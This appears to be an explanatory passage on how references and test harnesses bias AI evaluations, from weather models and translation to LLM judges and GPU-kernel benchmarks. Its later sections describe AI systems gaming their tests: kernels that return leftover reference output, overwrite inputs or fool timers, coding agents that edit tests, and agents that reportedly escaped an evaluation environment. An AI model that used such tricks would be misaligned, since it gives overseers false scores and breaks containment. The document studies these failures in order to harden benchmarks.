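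Some shared errors last longer. *Exploring the structure of time-correlated model errors* (2021), a study of the system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), notes that a model's systematic errors affect any check based on analyses. If a model is always too cold over a stretch of ocean with few instruments, its analysis will tend to be too cold there too, and averaging over more days won't remove the bias. For a thorough check, the study recommends unbiased observations, such as weather balloon measurements.

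### The limits of checking against observations

*On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) gives the same warning about models detailed enough to simulate individual storms. It describes observations as a potentially better reference because they are independent of the forecast, but notes that they can contain much larger random and systematic errors than an analysis. Observations also leave gaps, so a check against conventional instruments reveals little about forecast quality over the oceans, where such instruments are scarce.

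Quality control can also make the choice of observations depend on the model. Centres usually reject readings that differ too much from the short-range forecast, since a large difference often indicates a faulty instrument, but it can also mean that the forecast missed a storm. Suppose a forecast is wrong by 1 degree at nine stations and by 7 degrees at a tenth, and every instrument works properly. Its mean squared error is (9 + 49)/10 = 5.8. If quality control rejects the tenth reading and the evaluator uses only the accepted ones, the error drops to 1. Centres could avoid this by checking for faulty instruments against neighbouring stations instead of the forecast.

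An analysis can still be an adequate reference, as *Skill of Long-Range Forecasts of Ocean Wave Spectra* (2025) found for a US Navy forecasting system. The study compared wave forecasts with the system's own analysis and with satellite measurements. The results for 3 and 17 days ahead were largely consistent, although the correlation was always higher with the analysis. Errors shared by the forecasts and the analysis could explain that difference, as could noise in the satellite data. The agreement fits the Met Office results, in which using the ordinary analysis as the reference improved forecast scores most at short range.

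Many AI weather models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which complicates comparing them with traditional models. If ERA5 is a degree too cold in some valley, a model that imitates it well will be too cold there too, but will still score well when tested against ERA5. A thermometer in the valley would reveal the error. However, it measures one point, while the model predicts an average over an area many kilometres across, so some of the difference between them isn't model error.

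The scores are even harder to compare if each model has its own reference. *HealDA* (2026), which presents an AI method for producing analyses, examines this for the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how well a range of predicted values matches what happened. A smoother analysis with less fine detail is easier to match, much as JPEG compression made MRI scans easier to reconstruct. The choice of analysis can shift the score by the equivalent of a day, so that a three-day forecast might score like a two-day one, and the shift usually favours the AI model. *HealDA* equates a 24-hour improvement with about a decade of traditional model development. Analyses also differ in how long they accept observations after their nominal time, which can shift the error curves by 12 hours or more.

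### Translations made by correcting a draft

Translators often correct a machine's draft, a practice known as post-editing, because this is quicker than translating from scratch. If an evaluator later uses the corrected draft as a reference, the system that produced the draft has an advantage, because the translator may have kept its wording wherever it was acceptable. Another system whose wording is different but equally good gets a lower score.

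Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, measured this bias at Amazon, where translators had corrected English-to-Hindi drafts from older translation systems. They compared 24,220 corrected drafts with the original drafts and with translations by GPT-OSS 120B, a newer language model that they considered better overall. They measured the difference by translation edit rate (TER), the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the reference. The average TER was 0.426 for the old drafts and 0.517 for the newer model's translations. The corrected version was closer to the old draft in 55.3% of cases and closer to the newer model's in 23.7%, with the rest tied.

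The difference shows that translators kept much of the old wording, but not whether that wording was worse. A second experiment provides evidence on quality. Dhaipule and colleagues trained the newer model in several ways and scored each version on 5,000 further passages, using corrected drafts as references. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also checked each translation for seven kinds of problem without using the references. The table shows four of the versions. BAPO-Down and StalePO are training methods that learn from the corrections without treating the corrected draft as text to copy.

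| Version | BLEU (higher is better) | TER, in % (lower is better) | Change in share passing all seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.4 | 51.6 | – |
| Trained to imitate corrected drafts | 45.8 | 50.2 | +1.8 points |
| BAPO-Down | 41.0 | 56.8 | +7.4 points |
| StalePO | 36.4 | 53.5 | +14.9 points |

Professional translators also compared StalePO with the original model on 2,000 passages and found an improvement of 13.8 points, close to Claude's figure. Yet StalePO scored worse than the original on all four reference-based metrics in the study. One reason is that Amazon's style guide calls for conversational Hindi, such as एंटर (the English word "enter" in Hindi letters), but the corrected drafts often keep the formal दर्ज, so a translation that follows the guide loses points.

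Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that corrected drafts invert the quality ranking. Their results support this for StalePO and the original model, where human judges confirmed the difference. The inversion isn't complete, though, because BAPO-Down beats the original on both BLEU and the quality checks. Some of StalePO's lower score may also be deserved, because its pass rate for accuracy fell by 5.4 points according to Claude and 3.5 according to the translators. The imitation-trained version's high BLEU score is less surprising, because its training examples came from the same kind of text as the references.

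### References written by the systems themselves

Some evaluations now use references that no human has written or corrected. WMT's 2026 comparison of translation systems had no human references for ten language pairs, and *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes how substitutes were built. Seven models, each prompted in up to five ways, translated 3,277 documents. Three automatic metrics that need no reference scored the translations, and a program selected one for each document. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the final references, and no model supplied more than 25%.

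The metrics shared a serious weakness in that they could favour translations in the wrong language. In the program's first version, 154 of the selected translations appeared to be in the wrong language, such as fluent Russian in place of Kazakh, though nine of these were false alarms because the language detector confused Indonesian with Malay. Comparing the leading candidates with one another reduced the total only to 87, since several models could make the same mistake and their translations would then agree. Kanojia and colleagues removed the problem by penalising any translation that the language detector flagged. If they had not looked for it, a correct Kazakh translation would have lost points for differing from a Russian reference.

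To test the finished references, the researchers used them to score the competing systems with chrF, a metric based on matching sequences of characters, and compared the resulting ranking with that of human judges. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relationship. On 1,363 passages that also had a human translation written from scratch, τ was 0.83 with the machine-made references and 0.82 with the human ones. The machine-made references were therefore about as useful as the human ones for ranking the 30 systems in that comparison.

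However, GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score of the 38 systems but came eighth with human judges. An error like this has little effect on the overall agreement, because moving one system from eighth place to first reverses only 7 of the 703 possible pairings and lowers τ by about 0.02. A high τ shows that most pairs are in the right order, but it is weak evidence that a particular system that helped to write the references is ranked correctly.

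GPT-5.5's lead does not prove favouritism either, because chrF might overrate its style against any reference. Kanojia and colleagues recorded which model wrote each reference, so an evaluator could rescore every system without the documents whose references GPT-5.5 wrote. If its lead disappeared, it would probably have come from wording that GPT-5.5's outputs share with its own references.

### Labels made with the system's answer in view

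A reference can also depend on the system when a person makes the final decision. In medicine, a panel of doctors sometimes decides which patients were ill by reviewing all their records, including the result of the test under study. This is called incorporation bias, because the reference standard incorporates the test.

In the earlier example, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% missed 20 of 100 ill people and wrongly flagged 90 of 900 healthy ones. A panel would have diagnosed everyone correctly from the other evidence, but after seeing the test results, it agrees with the test in half of the cases where the test is wrong.

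| Test result | Panel decides ill | Panel decides healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 125 | 45 |
| Negative | 10 | 820 |

The test's sensitivity now appears to be 125/135, or 92.6%, and its specificity 820/865, or 94.8%. Both are too high because every test error the panel adopts is counted as a correct result. The selective checking of positive results described earlier also raised sensitivity, but it lowered specificity.

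The labels also make other tests look worse than they are. An equally good test whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first would correctly flag 72 of the 90 ill people whom the panel called ill, and wrongly flag about 4.5 of the 45 healthy people whom the panel also called ill. Its sensitivity would appear to be 76.5/135, or about 57%. The two tests would then seem to differ by 36 percentage points, purely because the panel had seen the results of one of them.

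The same arithmetic applies when a radiologist marks tumours after seeing an AI system's suggestions, or when an office worker categorises documents by approving a model's proposed labels. The size of the effect depends on how often people accept a wrong suggestion. An evaluator can measure this by showing the suggestions to a random subset of labellers and comparing how often each group gives the wrong answer the system proposed. Comparing only average speed or agreement would not be enough, because people who accept every suggestion also work quickly and agree with each other.

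### Judges related to the system

Many AI tests have no reference answers. Instead, a language model judges two systems' answers to a question and chooses the better one, so its preferences serve as the reference. Developers also use language models to write training data. If the judge wrote a system's training data, the system may have picked up traits that make the judge more likely to choose its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

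In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Copies of two smaller models were then trained on each set of answers, and the three large models judged these students against each other on two standard sets of questions. Because the students in a pair stayed the same while the judge changed, any difference in the verdict came from the judge.

For each student, Li and colleagues compared the win rate under its related judge with the average of its win rates under both judges in the pair:

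bias = (W_related − W_average) / W_average

The preference leakage score is the mean of this figure for the two students. With Mistral-7B students trained by GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the students were otherwise evenly matched, each would have won about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher was the judge and 38% when the other's teacher was. With the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the score was 27.9%.

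The bias depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. These are the average scores for Mistral students, using the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
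| Different series in the same family | 2.8% |

The effect was small or absent between GPT-4o and Llama, where the scores were −0.1% and 1.7% for the two kinds of student. It also depended on the training method. Training on the large model's preferences between pairs of answers lowered the score to 5.2%, and merely showing the student four example answers at the time of use removed the bias. When the researchers mixed the synthetic answers with other data, the bias grew with the synthetic share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

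The leakage score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which one is right. A separate test on answers that people had compared gives more direct evidence. A GPT-4 judge wrongly chose a related student's answer over the one people preferred more often than it made the opposite mistake, with a gap of 17.8 points.

Style appears to be one of the main causes. In another experiment, rewriting the answers to remove their distinctive style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their distinctive formatting cut it to 9.8%. The judges' preference did not seem to depend on consciously recognising the students, since the judges did little better than chance when asked to identify them. A small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time.

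Prompting the judge to avoid the bias did not help, and the gap went from 17.8 points to 18.3. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but this requires extra data and still leaves some bias. A simpler precaution is to choose a judge from another model family, as Dhaipule and colleagues did when they used Claude to judge GPT-OSS. The low GPT-4o and Llama scores suggest this may not always be necessary, but an evaluator can't know in advance, especially since developers often don't disclose whose answers they trained on.

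There is little evidence about how preference leakage affects public rankings. Li and colleagues treat three Vicuna models as students of GPT-4. AlpacaEval, which used GPT-4 as its judge, ranked these models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did on Chatbot Arena. That difference is small, and three models are too few to attribute it confidently to preference leakage. The three judges in the main experiment also date from 2024, so newer judges may show more or less bias.

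### When an assisted reference is worth using

Assisted references cost less, so an evaluator can afford more of them, and a machine can catch mistakes that a tired expert would make. In the WMT study, however, the same procedure produced both good and poor references. Human judges rated the references from GPT-5.5 and Gemini within two points of the strongest competing systems on a 100-point scale. When the selection program instead kept a translation from a specialised open model, the references scored 14 to 17 points below those systems.

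Letting a system help shape the reference answers can make them more accurate but still bias them in that system's favor. Suppose system A is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and system B on 80. Experts working alone make 80 mistakes, all on questions that both systems get right, so A appears to make 180 errors and B 160. Experts who see A's answers make only 40 mistakes, but in each case they accept a wrong answer from A to a question that B got right. A now appears to make 60 errors and B 120, so the more accurate references wrongly rank A ahead of B.

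To justify assisted references, an evaluator therefore needs to know how accurate they are and how far they share the system's errors. Both can be estimated on a random sample of cases if two experts separately produce references without seeing any system's output. Let v and w be the experts' errors, with the average error zero and no connection to each other or to e and u. Multiplying the system's differences from the two experts and averaging gives

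E[(e − v)(e − w)] = E[e²]

This is the system's true error, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how accurate the experts are. Replacing one expert with the assisted reference gives

E[(e − u)(e − v)] = E[e²] − E[eu]

For system A in the opening example, the results would be 4 and 2.5. The difference, 1.5, is the shared error, E[eu]. Substituting these values and the measured error of 2 into the original formula gives E[u²] = 2 − 4 + 3 = 1, the reference's own inaccuracy. If E[eu] is close to zero for every system, the evaluator can safely use the assisted references to rank them. If it is large for one system, the evaluator can correct that system's score or stop using its drafts.

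The method fails if the experts make the same mistakes, for example because they trained at the same hospital or follow the same faulty guideline. It also needs enough cases to estimate a covariance, which may be expensive. But the sample can be much smaller than the full test, so using assisted references for the rest still saves money.

### Outcomes that change because of a prediction

A system can influence the reference even when the reference is the actual outcome, because people often make predictions in order to change what happens. A model might correctly predict that, without treatment, each of 1,000 patients has a 30% risk of a heart attack, so 300 would have one. Doctors respond to the warning with a treatment that halves the risk, and 150 patients have heart attacks. An evaluator who compares the predictions with the outcomes would conclude that the model overstates risk by a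 factor of two, when it correctly predicted the risk without treatment and its warning prevented 150 heart attacks.

Unlike the refused borrowers, every patient has a recorded outcome. But those outcomes come from treated patients, and the model predicted the risk without treatment. If the developers retrain the model on the new records, it will predict a risk of 15%. Doctors who take that as the risk without treatment may then treat fewer people, and heart attacks will rise.

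Researchers in machine learning call such predictions performative, meaning that they influence the outcome they describe. Repeated retraining can settle on a figure that looks right but answers neither of the doctors' likely questions. Suppose that when the model predicts a risk of p, doctors treat a share 2p of the patients, so that a prediction of 30% leads them to treat 60%. With treatment still halving the risk, the overall rate of heart attacks is

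0.30 · (1 − p)

Patients in this example have a 30% risk without treatment and a 15% risk with it. When the model predicts 30%, some patients are treated as a result, and the observed rate is 21%. Retraining the model to predict 21% produces a rate of 23.7%, and further rounds settle at about 23.1%, where the prediction equals the result. The model then looks perfectly calibrated, but 23.1% is neither the treated nor the untreated risk, so it is a poor guide to whether someone needs treatment.

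A prediction can also come true because people acted on it, even when acting on it was a mistake. A hospital might, for example, give radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Two-year survival is 70% in the first group and 40% in the second, and a model predicts both rates correctly. The hospital then stops treating patients whose predicted survival is below 50%, believing that treatment does them little good. Without radiotherapy, only 10% of the fast-growing group survive for two years, so the decision causes 30 additional deaths.

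By one common measure, the model now performs better. The chance that it gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties split evenly, rises from 65% to 81%. This is because the policy has widened the gap between the groups in the direction the model predicted. The model's estimate for the fast-growing group is now too optimistic, since it predicts 40% survival and only 10% survive. But retraining would correct that estimate and make the case for withholding treatment look even stronger. Monitoring based on later outcomes could therefore lead a hospital to reject the heart model and keep the cancer model.

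The evaluator can avoid this by defining the target quantity in terms of a decision, such as a patient's risk without treatment or the benefit that treatment would bring. Records of patients whose doctors didn't consult the model can help estimate either, provided the records explain why some patients were treated and others weren't. Where ethics permit, a randomly chosen group whose care doesn't depend on the prediction gives a more reliable estimate. Whether the model is worth using is a separate question, which depends on whether patients do better when doctors have it.

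## How can a program change its test while the test is running?

A program that runs on the same computer as its test can change the inputs, the reference answers or the clock in a fraction of a second. When doctors act on a prediction, they also change the outcomes that an evaluator later compares with it, but that change takes months.

Well-documented examples come from GPU kernels. A graphics processing unit (GPU) carries out thousands of calculations at once, and a kernel is a small program that runs on it, such as one that multiplies two large tables of numbers. AI models consist largely of these calculations, so faster kernels make them cheaper to train and run. Few people can write fast kernels, and several companies now use language models to write them. The companies rely on automatic tests to check each new kernel's answers and measure its speed.

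### How KernelBench scores a kernel

KernelBench, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere released in 2025, has 250 tasks. Each task gives a language model a working program in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and asks for a faster replacement written in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 chains of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. The PyTorch program is the reference, and the replacement is the candidate. The original harness works in four steps:

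1. Generate random inputs and run the reference on them.
2. Run the candidate on the same inputs.
3. Compare the two outputs number by number, allowing for small rounding errors.
4. If they match, time both programs over repeated runs.

The score is the speedup:

speedup = reference time / candidate time

A candidate that takes 5 milliseconds where PyTorch takes 10 therefore scores 2.

The spelling corrector could overwrite its answer file only because it had a permission it didn't need. A GPU kernel, however, has to write to GPU memory to do its job, and an ordinary test harness keeps the inputs, the kernel's output and the reference output in that same memory.

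### Returning the reference's own answer

A program that needs somewhere to put its result requests a block of memory from PyTorch. To save time, PyTorch reuses blocks that other programs have finished with. Unless the program requests a cleared block, the one it gets still contains the previous program's numbers. This is normally harmless because a working kernel overwrites all of them.

Suppose the task is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the input is [1, −2, 3]. The reference writes [1, 0, 3] into a block of memory. The harness saves a copy of this answer for the comparison and releases the block. The candidate then allocates space for three numbers, receives the same block and returns it without calculating anything. The block still holds [1, 0, 3], so the candidate passes with a very large speedup.

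In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) describe this defect in KernelBench's harness, which they found while training a model to write kernels. They point out that a candidate could also pass after computing only part of its output correctly, since the reference's output left in memory would fill in the rest. The defect can therefore hide accidental bugs as well as reward deliberate cheating. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists kernels that do nothing yet pass because of memory reuse as a common pattern. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) warns that an agent could also write a program that finds and extracts the reference's results, because the reference runs first.

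Two published repairs prevent the candidate from receiving the reference's answer. Baronio and colleagues run the candidate first, before the reference has produced an answer. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, still run the reference first but keep its output in memory until the comparison ends. PyTorch can't reallocate a memory block that is still in use, so it has to give the candidate a different one.

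Keeping the output in memory prevents accidental reuse, but the answer is still on the GPU while the candidate runs, and a program that searched for it might find it. Running the candidate before the reference avoids this because no answer exists yet, but it gives the candidate access to the inputs before the reference has used them.

### Overwriting the inputs

Suppose the harness runs the candidate first, again on [1, −2, 3]. The candidate overwrites the input with [0, 0, 0] and returns [0, 0, 0]. The reference then reads the same memory and correctly computes the ReLU of the overwritten input, which is also [0, 0, 0]. The two outputs match, even though the correct output for the original input is [1, 0, 3].

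This trick would have failed in the original order, because the reference would have computed [1, 0, 3] before the candidate changed the input. Reordering the two runs can therefore remove one defect but introduce the other, as the table shows.

| Harness | Candidate returns recycled memory | Candidate zeroes the input and returns zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Reference first, output released | Passes | Fails |
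| Candidate first, shared input | Fails | Passes |
| Candidate first, separate copies of the input | Fails | Fails |

Separate copies of the input work because the candidate can change only its own copy. The reference still receives [1, −2, 3] and returns [1, 0, 3], which doesn't match the candidate's zeros. A harness can safely run the candidate first only if each run has its own inputs.

Keeping the reference's output in memory would also defeat this trick in a single comparison, but separate copies are still necessary. Some operations, such as reshaping a table, reuse the input's memory for their output, so a candidate that overwrites the input also overwrites the saved reference answer. A candidate could also answer the first of several trials correctly and then zero the input, which would make every later trial trivial if the harness reused that input. Tam and colleagues prevent this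 by inspecting each candidate's code before the test and rejecting any that modifies its inputs.

Even separate copies usually sit in memory that the candidate can reach, which is a reason to score outputs in a separate process.

KernelBench's references could themselves change the test. Some of its tasks use recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and store a running state. Several versions kept that state from one call to the next, so a second run on the same input started from a different point, even if the candidate had changed nothing. The Stanford lab fixed this by making the state an explicit input and output of each run.

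### Changing the clock

A candidate with correct outputs can still distort its measured time, for example by exploiting the repetition in step 4. Timing a single run is unreliable, so a harness might run the candidate 100 times on the same input and take the average. If the candidate does the calculation once, in 10 milliseconds, then stores the result and returns it almost instantly in the other 99 runs, its average is about 0.1 milliseconds, which makes it appear 100 times faster than it is.

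*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, documents candidates that recognise a repeated input by its memory address. Its harness copies the inputs and shifts their addresses by 256 bytes at each repetition. Copying alone might not be enough, because PyTorch could place each new copy at the old address, for the same reason that it recycles old outputs.

A program can also exploit streams, the separate queues in which a GPU handles its work. If the harness times only the main queue and the candidate puts its calculation in another, the timer can stop before the calculation ends. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that a model in training discovered this loophole in KernelBench by itself. The apparent speedup was 18-fold, but the real performance hadn't changed. *SOL-ExecBench* waits for all outstanding work to finish before it stops the timer, and checks that candidates haven't replaced the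 timing functions.

A candidate can also raise its measured speedup by slowing the reference. Some PyTorch settings affect everything running in the same process, including one that lets the GPU multiply matrices faster with slightly less precision. If the reference and the candidate both take 10 milliseconds, and the candidate switches off a fast mode so that only the reference slows to 20, the harness reports a speedup of 2. Tam and colleagues' harness restores the required settings before it times the reference and rejects candidates that change them.

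### Sakana AI's correction

In February 2025, Tokyo-based Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to convert PyTorch programs into kernels and improve them over many rounds. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outside analysts couldn't verify these figures, and Sakana then admitted that its system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

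Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces more of Sakana's statement. Sakana thanked readers who had tested its kernels and noticed the problem, reported that the system could also exploit some of the benchmark's tasks in other ways, and apologised. It said it had strengthened the harness and was revising its paper. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, summarising a Nikkei Asia report, quotes Ha as saying that preliminary results put the real gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level". That is a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times, compared with the 10 to 100 times the company had announced.

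The system could find the exploit without understanding the harness because it generated many candidates and built on those that scored best. Any candidate that happened to pass without doing the work would have had a large advantage. The same process finds good kernels when the test is sound. The size of the claim was itself a reason for suspicion, and the Stanford lab now advises comparing each result with the physical limits of the hardware.

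Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) presented robust-kbench, Sakana's replacement for KernelBench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. It tests kernels under more varied conditions and covers both the forward pass, which produces a neural network's outputs, and the backward pass, the calculation the network uses to learn from its errors. Language models screen candidate kernels for mistakes before the harness runs them. Lange and colleagues include examples of cheating kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times, and report that their new system still produces kernels faster than PyTorch for practical uses. An independent replication would be stronger evidence, since Sakana designed both the system and the benchmark, but the paper does document failures that embarrassed the company.

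### What models learn from a faulty score

A defect in a harness matters more when developers use the score to train a model, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Baronio and colleagues gave each correct kernel a score of

S = 0.3 + reference time / candidate time

and each incorrect kernel zero. A model that simply copied the PyTorch program got 1.3 for no useful work.

In one version of their training, the model wrote 16 kernels for each task, and the training method compared each score with the group's average:

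advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write similar code, and a negative one makes it less likely. If 15 honest attempts fail and one copy of the reference passes, the copy's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, while each honest failure gets about −0.26. These advantages would be the same if the copy scored 0.1 or 100, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the score. A weak model that rarely writes a correct kernel therefore learns mainly from its tricks. Baronio and colleagues saw frequent cheating in a 7-billion-parameter model and switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model partly for this reason.

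They also gave zero to any program containing code that falls back on PyTorch when a kernel fails, because some models had wrapped broken kernels in such code. Models can easily satisfy rules like this without doing the intended work. AutoTriton is an earlier model for writing kernels in the simpler language Triton. Its developers gave zero to code that lacked the label marking a Triton kernel, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *DR. KERNEL* that the model could still include a labelled kernel and never call it. About 10% of the released model's Level 1 programs involved cheating of some kind.

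Liu and colleagues' harness records which kernels actually run and marks a candidate incorrect if none do. It also gives no extra credit for speedups beyond 3x, which limits how much the model can gain from a timing error.

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, identified six tricks while training GPT-5 at the company Makora.

| Trick | What the code does |
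|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operation it was meant to replace |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result |
| No-op kernel | Adds zero or multiplies by one |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result |
| Ghost optimisation | Includes a kernel behind a condition that never lets it run |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel and never calls it |

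They check whether the program can reach its kernel, then use another copy of GPT-5 to judge whether the kernel does real work.

None of these six tricks changes the inputs, the reference or the clock, so the answers can be right and the timing accurate, usually with a speedup close to 1. The score is misleading only because it is meant to measure the model's skill at writing kernels, and PyTorch did the work. Someone who used such a program would lose little, whereas a kernel that returns recycled memory gives wrong answers outside the harness. AutoTriton's 10% is therefore not an estimate of how often models alter their tests, and may consist mostly of code that only appears to contain a working kernel.

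### Why GPT-5.5's speedup disappeared

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the test procedure affected the scores of seven recent models. Each model wrote five kernels for each task, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one. They averaged speedups with a geometric mean, so that a kernel twice as fast as PyTorch and one half as fast cancel out. The best model under the standard procedure, GPT-5.5, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed, but it averaged only 0.88 times under the stricter procedure, so its kernels were on average slower than the programs they were meant to replace.

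The stricter procedure makes two changes, one of which is a fairer baseline. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can multiply tables of numbers much faster in a mode called TF32, which rounds the numbers slightly. PyTorch users can turn it on with one setting. KernelBench had left it off for the reference, so a candidate that used it gained a large speedup over PyTorch without improving on what many users already had.

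The other change adds hidden tests. Each kernel has to handle the original random inputs and the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel that fails any of them counts as incorrect and is excluded from the speed average. The table shows how much of GPT-5.5's speedup each change removed at the two levels for which Zhang and colleagues describe the split.

| | Standard speedup | Removed by hidden tests | Removed by fairer baseline | Final speedup |
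|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.37 | 15% | 23% | 0.90 |
| Level 2 | 1.67 | 3% | 47% | 0.85 |

Most of the fall came from the baseline, and a smaller part came from the hidden tests. GPT-5.5 did not reach 1.43 mostly by cheating, although the paper's abstract puts more emphasis on models gaming the test. Not every failure on a hidden test was due to cheating either. One kernel calculated the variance of a set of numbers as the average of their squares minus the square of their average. This formula is correct in theory, but a computer loses precision when it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and the error became too large once the inputs were three times bigger.

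The clearest case of cheating was a ReLU kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for Level 1. KernelBench draws its random inputs from between 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. The kernel checked whether the input had the exact dimensions used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216. If so, it returned the input unchanged, for a 374-fold speedup. For any other dimensions, it ran a real ReLU kernel. One result of that size among 100 tasks multiplies the geometric mean speedup by 374^(1/100), or about 1.06, so this kernel could explain over a third of the drop in the Level 1 mean under the hidden tests.

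This kernel exploited the narrow range of the test inputs. It left the input, the reference and the clock intact, and its answer was right for every number in the test, so giving each run its own copy of the data wouldn't have stopped it. Testing it on tables of other sizes wouldn't have either, because it would then have run the real code. Multiplying the inputs by −1 exposed it, since ReLU should turn negative numbers into zeros and the kernel returned them unchanged.

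A similar shortcut is legitimate in three Level 2 tasks. Their operations cancel out, so the correct answer is zero for any input, and a program that returns zeros without calculating can be 30 to 200 times faster than PyTorch. Hidden tests could not detect the shortcut because its output is correct. Zhang and colleagues and Tam and colleagues both removed these tasks.

The stricter test also missed some cheating. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual check found that four were cheats and two were legitimate. Both models may have missed other cheats.

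The 0.88 figure comes from models that could not run and revise their code, so it doesn't measure how well AI can write kernels in general. When Zhang and colleagues switched to BF16, a less precise number format in which PyTorch already uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on Level 2. Tam and colleagues instead forbade candidates from lowering precision. Their best agent, which used the newer GPT-6 Sol and revised each kernel for 50 rounds, reached a geometric mean of 2.34 on 50 tasks. The two studies' results can't be compared directly because their models, tasks, baselines and numbers of attempts differ.

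### Coding agents that edit their tests

A coding agent can interfere with its test through shared files, much as a kernel can through shared memory. The agent usually works on a whole project, including the tests that check the code. Suppose a function should add up a list of prices but returns 5 for [2, 2], and a test expects 4. An agent that has to make the test pass can repair the function, change the expected answer to 5, or delete the test. In the scoring formula for the spelling corrector, changing the expected answer alters r, and deleting the test sets w to zero.

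Blocking all changes to test files would interfere with ordinary work, because programmers have to update tests when a program's requirements change. Whether a particular edit is correct or cheating can depend on the project.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark for observing this behaviour. The researchers looked for edited test files, ran extra tests hidden from the agents, and had language models judge the solutions. Codex running GPT-5 and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 both cheated explicitly. All three agents tested, including Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro, also behaved in ways the researchers judged to be misaligned, meaning contrary to what their developers intended. These models date from 2025, so the results don't show how current ones behave.

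Published rates vary widely. Hamin and Edelman reported a rate of at least 0.2% for disabled assertion checks, while Sydney Von Arx (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The two figures cover different models, tasks and definitions of cheating, so neither is a general rate for AI agents.

Agents can also act outside a project's files. According to OpenAI's technical report, in July 2026 agents under test left the evaluation environment and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

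### Three time horizons for one model

An evaluator who identifies every case of cheating still has to decide how to count it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gave three figures for the same model.

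| How METR counts runs with cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | About 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of them robust.

The rule for counting cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person a week. It solves 6 without cheating, fails 8 and cheats on 6. Its success rate is 30% (6/20) if cheating counts as failure, 43% (6/14) if the evaluator discards those runs, and 60% (12/20) if cheating counts as success. A week is within the model's time horizon under the last rule, but beyond it under the other two.

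Counting cheating as success overstates what the model can do, unless it would have solved all those tasks without cheating. Counting it as failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of them without cheating. Discarding the runs inflates the score if models cheat mostly on tasks they find hard, just as ignoring declined tasks does.

The two scores, with cheating counted as failure or as success, therefore form a range similar to the one for a system that declined 20 of its 100 tasks. METR could narrow that range by repeating the affected tasks with the shortcuts closed, provided the model didn't find new ones.

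## When should preprocessing count as part of the system?

When a kernel returns an answer left in memory, or an agent rewrites the test it has to pass, the score is clearly wrong. Preprocessing is harder to judge because the same step can invalidate one measurement and belong in another. Suppose the script that changes "rong" to "wrong" ships inside the spelling corrector. Users then get seven of the ten sentences corrected, so 7/10 is the right score for the product. For a software company that licensed the corrector without the script, the right score would be 6/10.

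Which figure is right depends on the target quantity. A component evaluation asks how good one part is, while a whole-system evaluation asks how good the result is by the time it reaches the user. Write x for what the user supplies, p for the preprocessing, f for the component, and m(y, x) for how well an output y serves x. Then

component score = m(f(x), x)

whole-system score = m(f(p(x)), x)

The preprocessing appears only in the second score, but both judge the output against x.

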